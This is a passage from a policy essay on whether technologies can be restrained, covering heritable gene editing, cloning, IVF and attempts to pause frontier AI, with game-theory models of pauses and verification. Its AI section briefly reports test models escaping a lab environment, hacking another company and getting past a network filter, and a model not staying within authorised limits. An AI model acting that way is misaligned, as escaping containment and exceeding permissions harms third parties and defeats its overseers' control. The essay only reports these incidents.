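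Researchers also depend on each other's approval to get grants and publish their results. *Nature* and *Science* both rejected the first paper on editing human embryos, partly on ethical grounds according to its lead author, although another journal published it in 2015. Governments can also end careers. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* reports that in November 2026 Chinese authorities dismissed two scientists and barred them from government projects for five years. The two had been treating a patient, but a scientist who edited embryos would face the same authorities.

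Such pressure works poorly on someone who expects fame to outweigh disapproval. He Jiankui would have known that his profession was against him, since most of the statements reviewed in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* opposed heritable editing at that time. Several American scientists knew something of his plans, and some urged him to stop, but none made the plans public. Professional norms gave them reason to disapprove but did not specify whom they should tell.

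### Whether cloning is a fair test

Barnett and colleagues reply that the benefits of cloning come too slowly for it to be a fair test, which seems right for governments. If a state had cloned a thousand brilliant physicists in 2000, the clones would only now be starting their careers. Many would not be physicists, since people with identical genes still differ a good deal.

Suppose the competitive gain of 30 in the two-country example arrives only after 25 years, and a government discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. The gain is then worth about 9 today (30 ÷ 1.05²⁵). If the harm of 20 comes at once, as failed pregnancies and sick children would, cloning leaves the country 11 worse off whatever its rival does, so it would abstain even without a treaty or a penalty.

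The reply works less well for clinics, which would collect their fees within months. Clonaid advertised cloning for $200,000, and some infertile or bereaved couples might have paid. But couples who cannot use their own eggs or sperm can usually use a donor's, so the market was probably small. Clinics also could not promise a healthy baby. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, their more successful attempt used 79 embryos and 21 surrogate mothers to produce two surviving infants. Fertility doctors would have had good reason to avoid such a procedure even if it were legal.

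Cloning is therefore a doubtful case of suppression, because poor results partly explain why it has not been adopted. Restraint may also have kept the technique from improving, since nobody could practise on people. Barnett and colleagues can reasonably exclude cloning as a test of their claim about quick, overwhelming advantages, but it still counts against their broader claim that people's choices make almost no difference. The delay has already lasted thirty years, longer than most delays governments consider.

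### Why in vitro fertilisation spread

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, met many of the same objections. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who were developing IVF, partly because it doubted that the procedure was safe or ethical. The theologian Paul Ramsey argued in 1972 that IVF was an immoral experiment on the children it might produce. In 1973 a department head at a New York hospital, after discovering that a colleague was attempting IVF for a patient, Doris Del-Zio, ended the attempt by removing the culture from its incubator.

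Edwards and Steptoe carried on with private money. Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in England in July 1978, apparently healthy. A jury awarded Del-Zio $50,000 the following month. IVF births soon followed in Australia and the United States, and more than ten million children have now been born through the procedure. The Catholic Church still opposes IVF, but few governments do.

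After a healthy baby was born through IVF, most people dropped the objection that it would produce damaged children. Many women with blocked fallopian tubes had no other way to have a genetically related child and were willing to pay for treatment, which made government funding less important. The US government funded no IVF research on embryos throughout the 1980s, yet American clinics grew on patients' fees.

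The births of 2018 had no such effect, because He Jiankui had offered a risky solution to a problem that doctors could already solve. Most couples with an inherited disease can also avoid passing it on without editing, by testing several IVF embryos and implanting a healthy one. If one parent carries a single copy of a harmful dominant gene, each embryo has a 50% chance of inheriting it, so the chance that five embryos all inherit it is only 1 in 32. Demand for editing to prevent disease would come mainly from couples who produce very few embryos, or whose embryos would all be affected. Demand for editing to make children taller or cleverer could be much larger, though it is far harder because those traits depend on a great many genes.

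### Companies, moratorium calls and new laws since 2025

Investors have started to fund heritable editing. Three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced their interest in it in 2025. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting in Berkeley that June at which about 100 people, including scientists and would-be parents, discussed editing embryos to prevent disease and increase intelligence. Preventive's chief executive, Lucas Harrington, has estimated that editing an embryo might cost only about $5,000.

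In May 2025, three scientific and industry bodies, including the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable gene editing. They cited the lack of safety evidence, the small number of uses and the lack of ethical agreement (ISCT, 2025). Their members develop treatments for existing patients and would suffer if a scandal over edited babies turned the public against gene editing. The statement has no legal force, as BioNews points out. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated the call in August 2026.

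Two of the start-ups have since closed, Bootstrap Bio in late 2025 and Manhattan Genomics in March 2026. WIRED, in a report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, blamed money problems and internal conflict. Neither closure is good evidence that the moratorium call worked. Manhattan's co-founder, Cathy Tie, promptly founded another company, Origin Genomics, which tests editing tools on stem cells taken from donated embryos.

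Tie hopes to gather enough safety data to persuade Congress to let the FDA consider trials, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). One couple has invested in the company and donated three embryos with a mutation that causes bowel cancer. They had already tried to select a healthy embryo through IVF, but found only one and lost the pregnancy. Parents like these could make a sympathetic case for changing the law, much as infertile couples did for IVF.

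The safety objection is also getting weaker. Hunt describes two new studies of human embryos that used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought six years earlier that editing embryos was "a non-starter" but now thinks its use in treatment might eventually be possible. She and other scientists still see large obstacles. If researchers overcome them, a moratorium that rests mainly on safety will be harder to defend.

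Governments have meanwhile tightened the rules. Japan was the only G7 country without legal restrictions on using gene-edited embryos in patients, according to the Science Council of Japan. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* reports that in July 2026 Japan's parliament made implanting such an embryo punishable by up to ten years in prison. The ban takes effect in July 2027 and leaves basic research legal. UA.News' *Japan to introduce penalties for reproductive genome editing* reports that the bioethicist Tsutomu Sawai thinks new safety data or changing ethical views could justify revising the ban.

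For now, the restraint on adoption is holding. No confirmed birth of an edited child has occurred since He's experiment, and Origin is seeking permission instead of quietly opening a clinic abroad. Development continues almost everywhere that allows embryo research, so the restraint depends increasingly on clinics and legislatures.

Restraint on heritable gene editing is most likely to fail through leakage to countries that don't regulate it. Three-person IVF, which combines the parents' DNA with a donor's mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, is already spreading this way. The FDA is barred from considering it in the United States, so in 2016 a New York doctor announced that he had transferred such an embryo to a patient in Mexico, and that she had given birth to a boy. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, a 2026 investigation by the medical news site STAT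 found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely sell the procedure. Edited embryos would be just as easy to move across a border, and a couple who went abroad could come home before the child was born.

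## Attempts to slow frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

A cloned physicist would take about 25 years to become useful to a government, but a better AI model can win customers within weeks of its release. Frontier AI companies compete for the same customers, engineers and chips, and many American politicians see the technology as a contest with China. The competition argument should therefore apply to frontier AI if it applies to anything. People have still tried to slow frontier AI since 2023, first with open letters and company promises and then, in 2026, with actual pauses.

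### Open letters and a dropped pledge

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, called for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. He has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him anyway, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The proposal was for all the laboratories to stop together, but it gave them no way to check on one another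 and no reason to fear continuing alone.

In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically useful thinking. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development was safe and the public strongly supported it. AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned in reply that an American halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China", where the head of Alibaba had just announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

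In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, unilaterally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation had not yet arisen, so Anthropic gave up the pledge because of competition it expected, before the pledge had made it fall behind.

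The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence of a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The other is when all its close competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic cannot. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay when several developers are similarly advanced and one is careless, although a delay would probably matter most then. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

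In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition: its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards Anthropic had envisaged. Even a company without competitors would struggle to keep a promise to stop at a threshold that nobody can identify. But an executive quoted by Semafor cited competition directly, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

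The cheaper parts of the policy lasted. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 and says the cost was reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first policy. This fits the two-country example, since a rival gains little by omitting a cheap safeguard.

### The employees' letter and the pauses of 2026

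On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026). They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make this possible. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. Their main worry was that AI systems would soon automate AI research and speed up the development of their own successors.

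An industry's own staff rarely ask the government for the means to restrain it. DuPont similarly supported international limits on CFCs, but it expected to sell the substitutes. AI companies have no substitute to sell, though a rule that bound all of them would preserve their relative positions. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Meta's chief scientist signed it, but on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the rival laboratories' talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports.

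A week before the letter, according to CNN, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work.

Some of the pauses applied to training. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

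OpenAI also restricted its internal use of models. In early August it paused internal work on Astra, its next flagship model, wherever stricter controls were not met, according to Reuters. It went further in late September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

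A pause in release is different again, because the developer can keep using and improving the unreleased model. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its other pauses. It later shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

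A company can evidently stop important work for weeks during intense competition. But OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop, since a model that hacks other companies exposes its maker to lawsuits and investigations. In the terms of the two-country example, an unusually large share of the harm H fell on the company itself. Its rivals did not wait. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, days after OpenAI's broadest pause.

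Amodei proposed a broader approach than these separate pauses. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind its competitors, but coordinating the pace of progress requires other companies to take part.

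Two recent government arrangements on AI do not commit anyone to a pause. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China called the latter simply an AI dialogue in its statement. The incident channel could make a later agreement easier.

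### When a country would pause out of self-interest

Roussel and colleagues argue that two rival states might stop developing superintelligence for selfish reasons. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letters of 2023 and 2025, and their paper has not yet been peer-reviewed. Their model is still useful because it shows what a government would have to believe to stop for those reasons.

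Each of two states chooses to race or to pause. The choice depends on four things:

- the capability gap between them, which determines who is likelier to win if both act alike;
- the winner's advantage, W, which is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if the loser does just as well;
- the cost of losing control of superintelligence, C, measured against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1;
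- the uncertainty, σ, which makes the outcome of the race harder to predict.

The researchers assume that a winner who raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, which would ruin both countries, while a winner who paused has none. Racing makes a country likelier to win. A country does better by pausing alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1,

where q is the country's chance of losing when both act alike. It does better by pausing even while its rival races if

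C ≥ (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

For equally matched countries, q is one half. The formulas then give these results:

| | Both race | Both racing and both pausing are stable | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
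| Smaller prize, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues call the outcome in which both countries race "Preemption", which includes the prisoner's dilemma. In the middle column, "Trust", each country would pause if it were sure that the other would, as in the coordination game that the Montreal Protocol's trade ban created. In "Safe Harmony", C is high enough that both pause without needing assurance.

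The fourth outcome, "Subversion", occurs only when the rivals are unequal. Suppose one country would win nine times out of ten if both acted alike, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. Once C passes about 1.0, this country pauses regardless of what its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and prefers to win safely. The weaker country keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Between those values, only the leader pauses. A large American lead could therefore make it easier for the United States to pause but harder for China.

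Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 per cent figure by judgement, after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In those surveys, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often around 5 per cent, and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents see at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on that scale. The surveys covered the overall danger from advanced AI and did not measure how much of it a pause would remove. In the model, a pause is assumed to remove all of it.

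The model also assumes that neither country loses anything by waiting, and that even if both pause, one of them ends up with safe superintelligence. Uncertainty in the formulas affects only who wins, although the researchers describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. A government that expected a pause to last for decades, or to leave much of the danger in place, would need a higher C than the table shows.

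### How long two rivals could pause together

Roussel and colleagues model a single decision, but a pause has to continue month after month. The economist Gan (2026) asks in *Agreements Have a Clock* how long two countries could keep one going.

Gan starts with a country that pauses alone. Its follower is six months behind and advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Suppose the gap is 100 units, and each month the follower's own research closes 2.5 units and learning from the leader closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The follower closes 12.5 units a month at first, and at that rate it would catch up in 8 months. But there is less left to learn as the gap shrinks, so catching up takes about 16 months. In Gan's version, the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month gap.

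Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time as inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated that 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress would have to come from copying for the two figures to be consistent. Nobody has measured the real share. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up sooner, about six months into an American pause.

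If both countries pause, the gap stays at six months. But they keep buying chips, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, so a country that secretly broke the agreement later in the pause would catch up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it did so a year later and 5.7 months after two years. The other country would have less time to notice and respond.

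Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. He values the outcome for each country at 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.6. If a cheat is caught in time, it ends up in the race and gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 per cent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5.

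As the time to respond gets shorter, inspectors have to work harder to keep that chance at 32 per cent. Neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. With Gan's monitoring costs, the necessary inspections reach that limit in month 18.9 of the pause, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up, and after that neither country gains by cooperating.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation pays |
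|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |

The calculation stops applying at 31.8 months, because by then a cheater could not catch up before the planned three-year pause ended. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which would need much better terms than those in Gan's main example.

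Gan says he chose the payoffs, monitoring costs and growth rates as illustrations. The result is especially sensitive to the assumed risk of catastrophe. He bases the payoffs on a 40 per cent risk if both countries race, but his simulation of AI development uses 75 per cent if a single country develops AI at full speed. When he puts the simulation's risks into the game, cooperation is worthwhile only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

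In the simulation, the agreement to pause fails before month 6.1 because racing is then so dangerous that a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep pausing than join the race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the rival. The Montreal Protocol's threat to stop trading did not have this weakness. Safety research during the pause eventually makes a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible. But if the simulated danger is only 25 per cent, avoiding a race is worth so little that the agreement collapses almost immediately.

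Gan may overstate how hard agreement would be, because he counts cheating as successful once the follower passes the level at which the leader paused. In his simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart after three years and still reach the most advanced AI first. If all that matters is who gets there first, the follower has little reason to cheat.

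The simulation also suggests that a pause could reduce the chance of catastrophe, from 80 per cent if both countries race to 7 per cent if both pause for two years while safety research continues. But this assumes that the danger ends when the first country reaches the most advanced AI. If the other country continues developing its own, the chance of catastrophe after the same pause is 79 per cent. Gan takes each country's payoffs as given and does not weigh the wider benefits that people would forgo during a pause, a trade-off that Bostrom has modelled separately.

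### Catching a secret training run

Cheating can often succeed even under an agreement that deters it. In Gan's main example, a country that cheats despite the monitoring has a 68 per cent chance of getting away with it. Even if both countries spent everything that cooperation was worth to them, a secret programme begun on the first day would still have about a 50 per cent chance of not being detected in time. A government that believed superintelligence might kill everyone would be unlikely to accept those odds.

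Better monitoring would help attempts to slow frontier AI more than almost anything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for hidden data centres. Only a few factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow the chips from the factory, count them in data centres and install cameras to make sure nobody moves them. Inspectors could start now if governments let them in.

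Working out what the chips are doing is harder. People could keep using existing AI systems during a pause, so inspectors would need to tell ordinary use from the training of a new model. One promising method limits how much data can pass between groups of chips. Each group could still send text answers to users, but groups could not exchange the much larger amounts of data needed to train a big model together.

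Training runs spread across many small sites are the hardest to detect. A secret training run leaves no trace in the air, as illegal CFC-11 did. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the verification methods they examined still need years of research.

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how strict the rules might have to be. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover training runs of that size. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 leading AI chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. It would restrict some research too, because better methods let developers build the same model with fewer operations.

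The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for intrusive inspection when they agreed to let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. But they could count missiles, and an agreement that let both sides keep some missiles could survive a few errors. A single hidden copy of a dangerous model might defeat an AI agreement.

### Other countries and unconvinced governments

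An agreement between the United States and China would not cover developers in other countries. Scher and colleagues think the closest of these would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect most countries to join once the two leading powers have agreed. For countries that do not join, they suggest sanctions, export controls on chips and, if necessary, disruption of those countries' projects.

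This is more plausible than it would be for most technologies, because so few companies make the chips. The threat of sanctions would also be more credible if the United States and China had already given up the technology, since a holdout would then threaten both. But Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries to their model would make a pause less likely to be stable, because it would raise the chance that one of them values the prize highly or doubts the danger.

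Doubt about the danger is probably the largest obstacle now. Both models depend on what governments believe. In the first row of the table for equally matched countries, each will pause if the other does once C passes 1.6. If a government thought racing gave it the same advantage but carried a 1 per cent risk instead of 15 per cent, it would pause only if it thought losing control was about 38 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

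Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the risk more seriously. They cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, the safety institutes that several governments then founded, and polls in which most Americans supported restraint. Much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, but Anthropic, in explaining its new policy, describes a later shift towards competitiveness and economic growth. The incidents of 2026 may since have changed some minds, but neither the White House accord nor the talks with China restrict how fast anyone may develop AI.

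In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and give three reasons to think a race would be a mistake: the United States might lose it, it could lead to war, and the winner might lose control of what it had built. They also argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could provoke the race it is trying to win, because each government acts on what it expects the other to do.

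China's intentions are hard for outsiders to judge, and a wrong guess by the American government would harm the United States. But the two governments would give up far less by holding a dialogue than by pausing, and each could learn whether the other is interested before either has to stop anything.

### Whether governments will keep the option

Governments that reject a pause today might want one later. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) examines whether they would still be able to impose it. Barnett, who is not the Barnett of Mechanize, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Scher and his colleagues. The institute favours halting the development of superintelligence.

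He classifies possible changes by how easily governments could reverse them. A government could, for example, reverse a refusal to allow inspections or reduce the political influence of AI companies. Chips would be difficult to collect once they had spread to thousands of small owners. Some changes are almost impossible to undo, including better training methods and the creation of a dangerous model.

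Better methods could undermine any limit based on computing power. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 100 times the legal limit today, developers could build an equally capable one within the limit after about four years at the slower rate, or just over one year at the faster rate. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

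A pause is much easier to enforce if it begins before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so a country that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that it had kept no copy.

Frontier AI is harder to slow when companies publish their models for anyone to download. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra before release, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Days before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter defending the practice of publishing models. Willison noted that Anthropic did not sign, though the company said it had never advocated a ban on such releases.

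Nobody knows when governments would lose the ability to impose a pause. Peter Barnett admits that there is no clear point of no return, and concludes that governments should act early. The same uncertainty makes it hard to persuade a sceptical government that it must act this year rather than in five years.

He recommends measures that would not slow AI by themselves, such as tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated in a few places, and requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities. He describes the drawbacks as relatively small but does not estimate them, and some could be considerable. Chips that stopped working unless they reported their location would give governments a new means of surveillance, and discouraging sales to small buyers would strengthen the large cloud companies that rent them computing power instead. Even so, these measures would have much smaller drawbacks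 than a pause, and a government could adopt many of them without waiting for its rivals.

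## What the cases share and where they differ

The seven cases range from a 50-mile ban on spinning machines to a treaty with 198 members. The table compares them on the points that should matter if the competition argument is right. A defector is anyone who goes ahead while others hold back. The delays are approximate, and most of the restraints are still in force, so those delays may grow.

| | Who held back | Gain to a defector | Substitutes | Visibility of violations | Penalty | Delay | Reach |
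|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Textile machinery** | Guilds, crowds, local magistrates | Large, taken from nearby towns | Handwork, much slower | High | Lawsuits, riots, wrecked machines | 10 to 20 years | Towns and counties |
| **Port automation** | A dockworkers' union | Small, since most cargo cannot move | Conventional cranes, about as productive | High for cranes, low for software | $10,000 a day, or a strike | At least 8 years | Atlantic and Gulf coasts |
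| **Nuclear power** | Regulators, voters, local campaigns | Small, or negative where coal is cheaper | Coal and gas | High | Extra building costs, or a ban | About 50 years in the US, nearly 40 in Italy | Some countries |
| **GM crops** | The EU and its members | Moderate for growers, smaller for countries | Conventional seed, imported GM feed | High for foreign genes, low for small edits | No permission to plant, lost sales | Nearly 30 years | Europe and some suppliers |
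| **CFCs** | Nearly all governments | Small once substitutes existed | New coolants | Moderate, after years of measurement | Loss of trade with members | Over 30 years in rich countries | Worldwide |
| **Cloning and heritable editing** | Legislatures, clinics, researchers | Slow for states, small for clinics | IVF, donors, embryo testing | Low until someone announces a birth | Prison, loss of licence or career | About 30 years for cloning; one known breach for editing | Nearly worldwide |
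| **Frontier AI** | Single companies | Large and fast | Older, weaker models | Low | Little from outsiders | Weeks | A few companies |

### What goes with lasting restraint

Restraint lasted longest where those who broke it could gain little at their rivals' expense. Towns that used spinning machines took customers from neighbouring towns, and the towns and counties that resisted textile machines held out for twenty years at most. AI companies compete even harder, and their pauses lasted weeks. Breaking restraint on nuclear power, GM crops, CFCs or cloning offered less advantage, and people have held these technologies back for about thirty years or more.

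The competition argument predicts this pattern. In several cases, though, governments changed the gain from using a technology, which people who make the argument usually treat as fixed. Members of the Montreal Protocol threatened to stop buying from countries that had not joined. Stricter American rules helped make nuclear power more expensive than coal. The EU allowed imports of GM feed, so its pig farmers lost little when its maize growers did without GM seed. Nobody has yet found a comparable way to reduce what an AI company gains by continuing to develop AI.

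The restraints that lasted also covered most of the places where customers could go instead, though not always the whole world. The dockworkers' contract covers two coasts, which is enough because most cargo cannot go elsewhere, whereas Leicester's ban covered only the surrounding area.

Close substitutes made the long delays easier to tolerate. A country without nuclear reactors could burn coal, and a couple who could not clone a child could often use donor eggs or sperm. The spinning machine had no close substitute, because hand-spinning was far less productive.

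Governments backed most of the restraints that lasted. The British Parliament, by contrast, refused to ban spinning machines and later sent troops against the people who broke them.

### What seems to matter less

A formal agreement was not always necessary. The treaty on CFCs worked, but cloning has stayed unused for about as long without a treaty, and the EU's first freeze on GM crops had no legal basis.

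Visibility did not help much on its own either. Nobody could hide a water-powered spinning mill, but seeing one gave its opponents no power over a mill in another county. Some Chinese factories hid their use of CFC-11 for years, and the treaty survived. Visibility matters most when a defector gains a lot and its rivals would respond if they knew, as would be the case if two countries agreed to pause AI.

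Motives do not explain why some efforts succeeded and others failed. Dockworkers and hand-spinners both wanted to protect their incomes, but the dockworkers have done much better.

The cases also differ in how much cheating can occur before a restraint fails. AI Impacts points out that the harm from most past technologies grew with the amount in use. Two nuclear plants, for example, produce about twice as much waste as one. But a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, a restraint on AI could fail completely even if it worked as well as the one on CFCs, under which some cheating went undetected for a few years.

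### How far to trust the comparison

Seven hand-picked cases cannot establish a success rate, and they cannot isolate causes because the features in the table vary together. In the CFC case, for example, there were close substitutes, a credible penalty and willing governments, so nobody can tell which of these was essential.

Most of the seven technologies also benefited their users less than a general-purpose technology does. Electricity and computers improve work in almost every industry, whereas a country loses little by doing without GM maize. Frontier AI is the clearest general-purpose technology of the seven and has by far the shortest delay, but it is only one case, and attempts to slow it began only in 2023. Evidence about many more technologies can partly make up for these weaknesses.

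### How long technologies usually take to spread

A technology's adoption lag in a country is the time between its invention and its first use there. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and solar power, and found an average of 41 years in 139 countries.

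These lags are so long that a country can adopt a technology decades after its neighbour without anyone having held it back. Buyers may lack money or skills, and a car is of little use without roads and petrol stations. Late adoption alone therefore doesn't show that opponents delayed a technology. Showing that requires a comparison with similar places where nobody opposed it. Leicester can be compared with other English counties, which adopted machine spinning while Leicester still spun by hand.

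The lags have also become much shorter. According to Fink and colleagues, a technology invented a century after another took about two-thirds less time to reach countries. The average lag was 117 years for mechanical spindles, 49 for electricity, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Ten years is less than a tenth of the average lag for spindles but five times the lag for 4G, so a government that wants to delay a new technology by ten years today is attempting something more unusual than Leicester's magistrates did.

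Considered separately, differences between technologies accounted for about 58 per cent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 28 per cent. This fits the table, where a technology's features seem to matter more than who tried to restrain it. But some of the 58 per cent reflects the general acceleration, because each technology belongs to a particular period.

The figures are estimates because the researchers inferred each arrival date from later growth in use. This method gave plausible and precise dates for only 57 per cent of country-technology pairs. Like Milner and Solstad's data, theirs leave out any technology suppressed everywhere.

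### When an old industry can block a new one

Some of the delay is deliberate. In the fifteenth century, the scribes' guild of Paris kept printing out of the city for twenty years. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2006) uses a mathematical model to work out when an established industry can delay a new technology.

In the model, the old industry offers politicians money to regulate its new competitor. Politicians accept if the money makes up for the risk of losing office and the difficulty of getting past courts and other institutions. The industry will pay at most the profit it expects to make during the delay. An industry of many small competing firms makes too little profit to pay enough, so the new competitor spreads quickly.

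How much better the new technology is also matters, because an established industry can block a modest improvement but not a dramatic one. Suppose that regulation adds 30 per cent to the cost of using the new technology. If the technology is 50 per cent more productive than the old one, customers switch anyway, and the old industry would waste its money lobbying for the regulation. If it is only 20 per cent more productive, customers stay with the old one.

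Comin and Hobijn could not observe lobbying directly, so they looked for its effects in the spread of 20 technologies across 23 industrial countries. If the model is right, military rule, weak courts and a lack of democracy should slow a technology with a close older rival more than one without. They found this for every such institution they tested. A general handicap such as poverty should slow both kinds of technology, so the difference is evidence of lobbying, though only indirect.

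Railways in nineteenth-century China illustrate the mechanism. Boat owners, and officials who profited from shipping the rice tax by canal, got permits refused and bridges blown up. By the end of the century China had 829 kilometres of railway, while Spain had thirteen times as much on about a nineteenth of the land. Spain's government was also autocratic for much of the period, but the country had no navigable rivers and so no canal interests to fight the railways. The two countries differed in many other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive. In 1895 China lost a war to Japan, the kind of defeat one would eventually expect if the competition argument is right, although its lack of railways was hardly the only reason.

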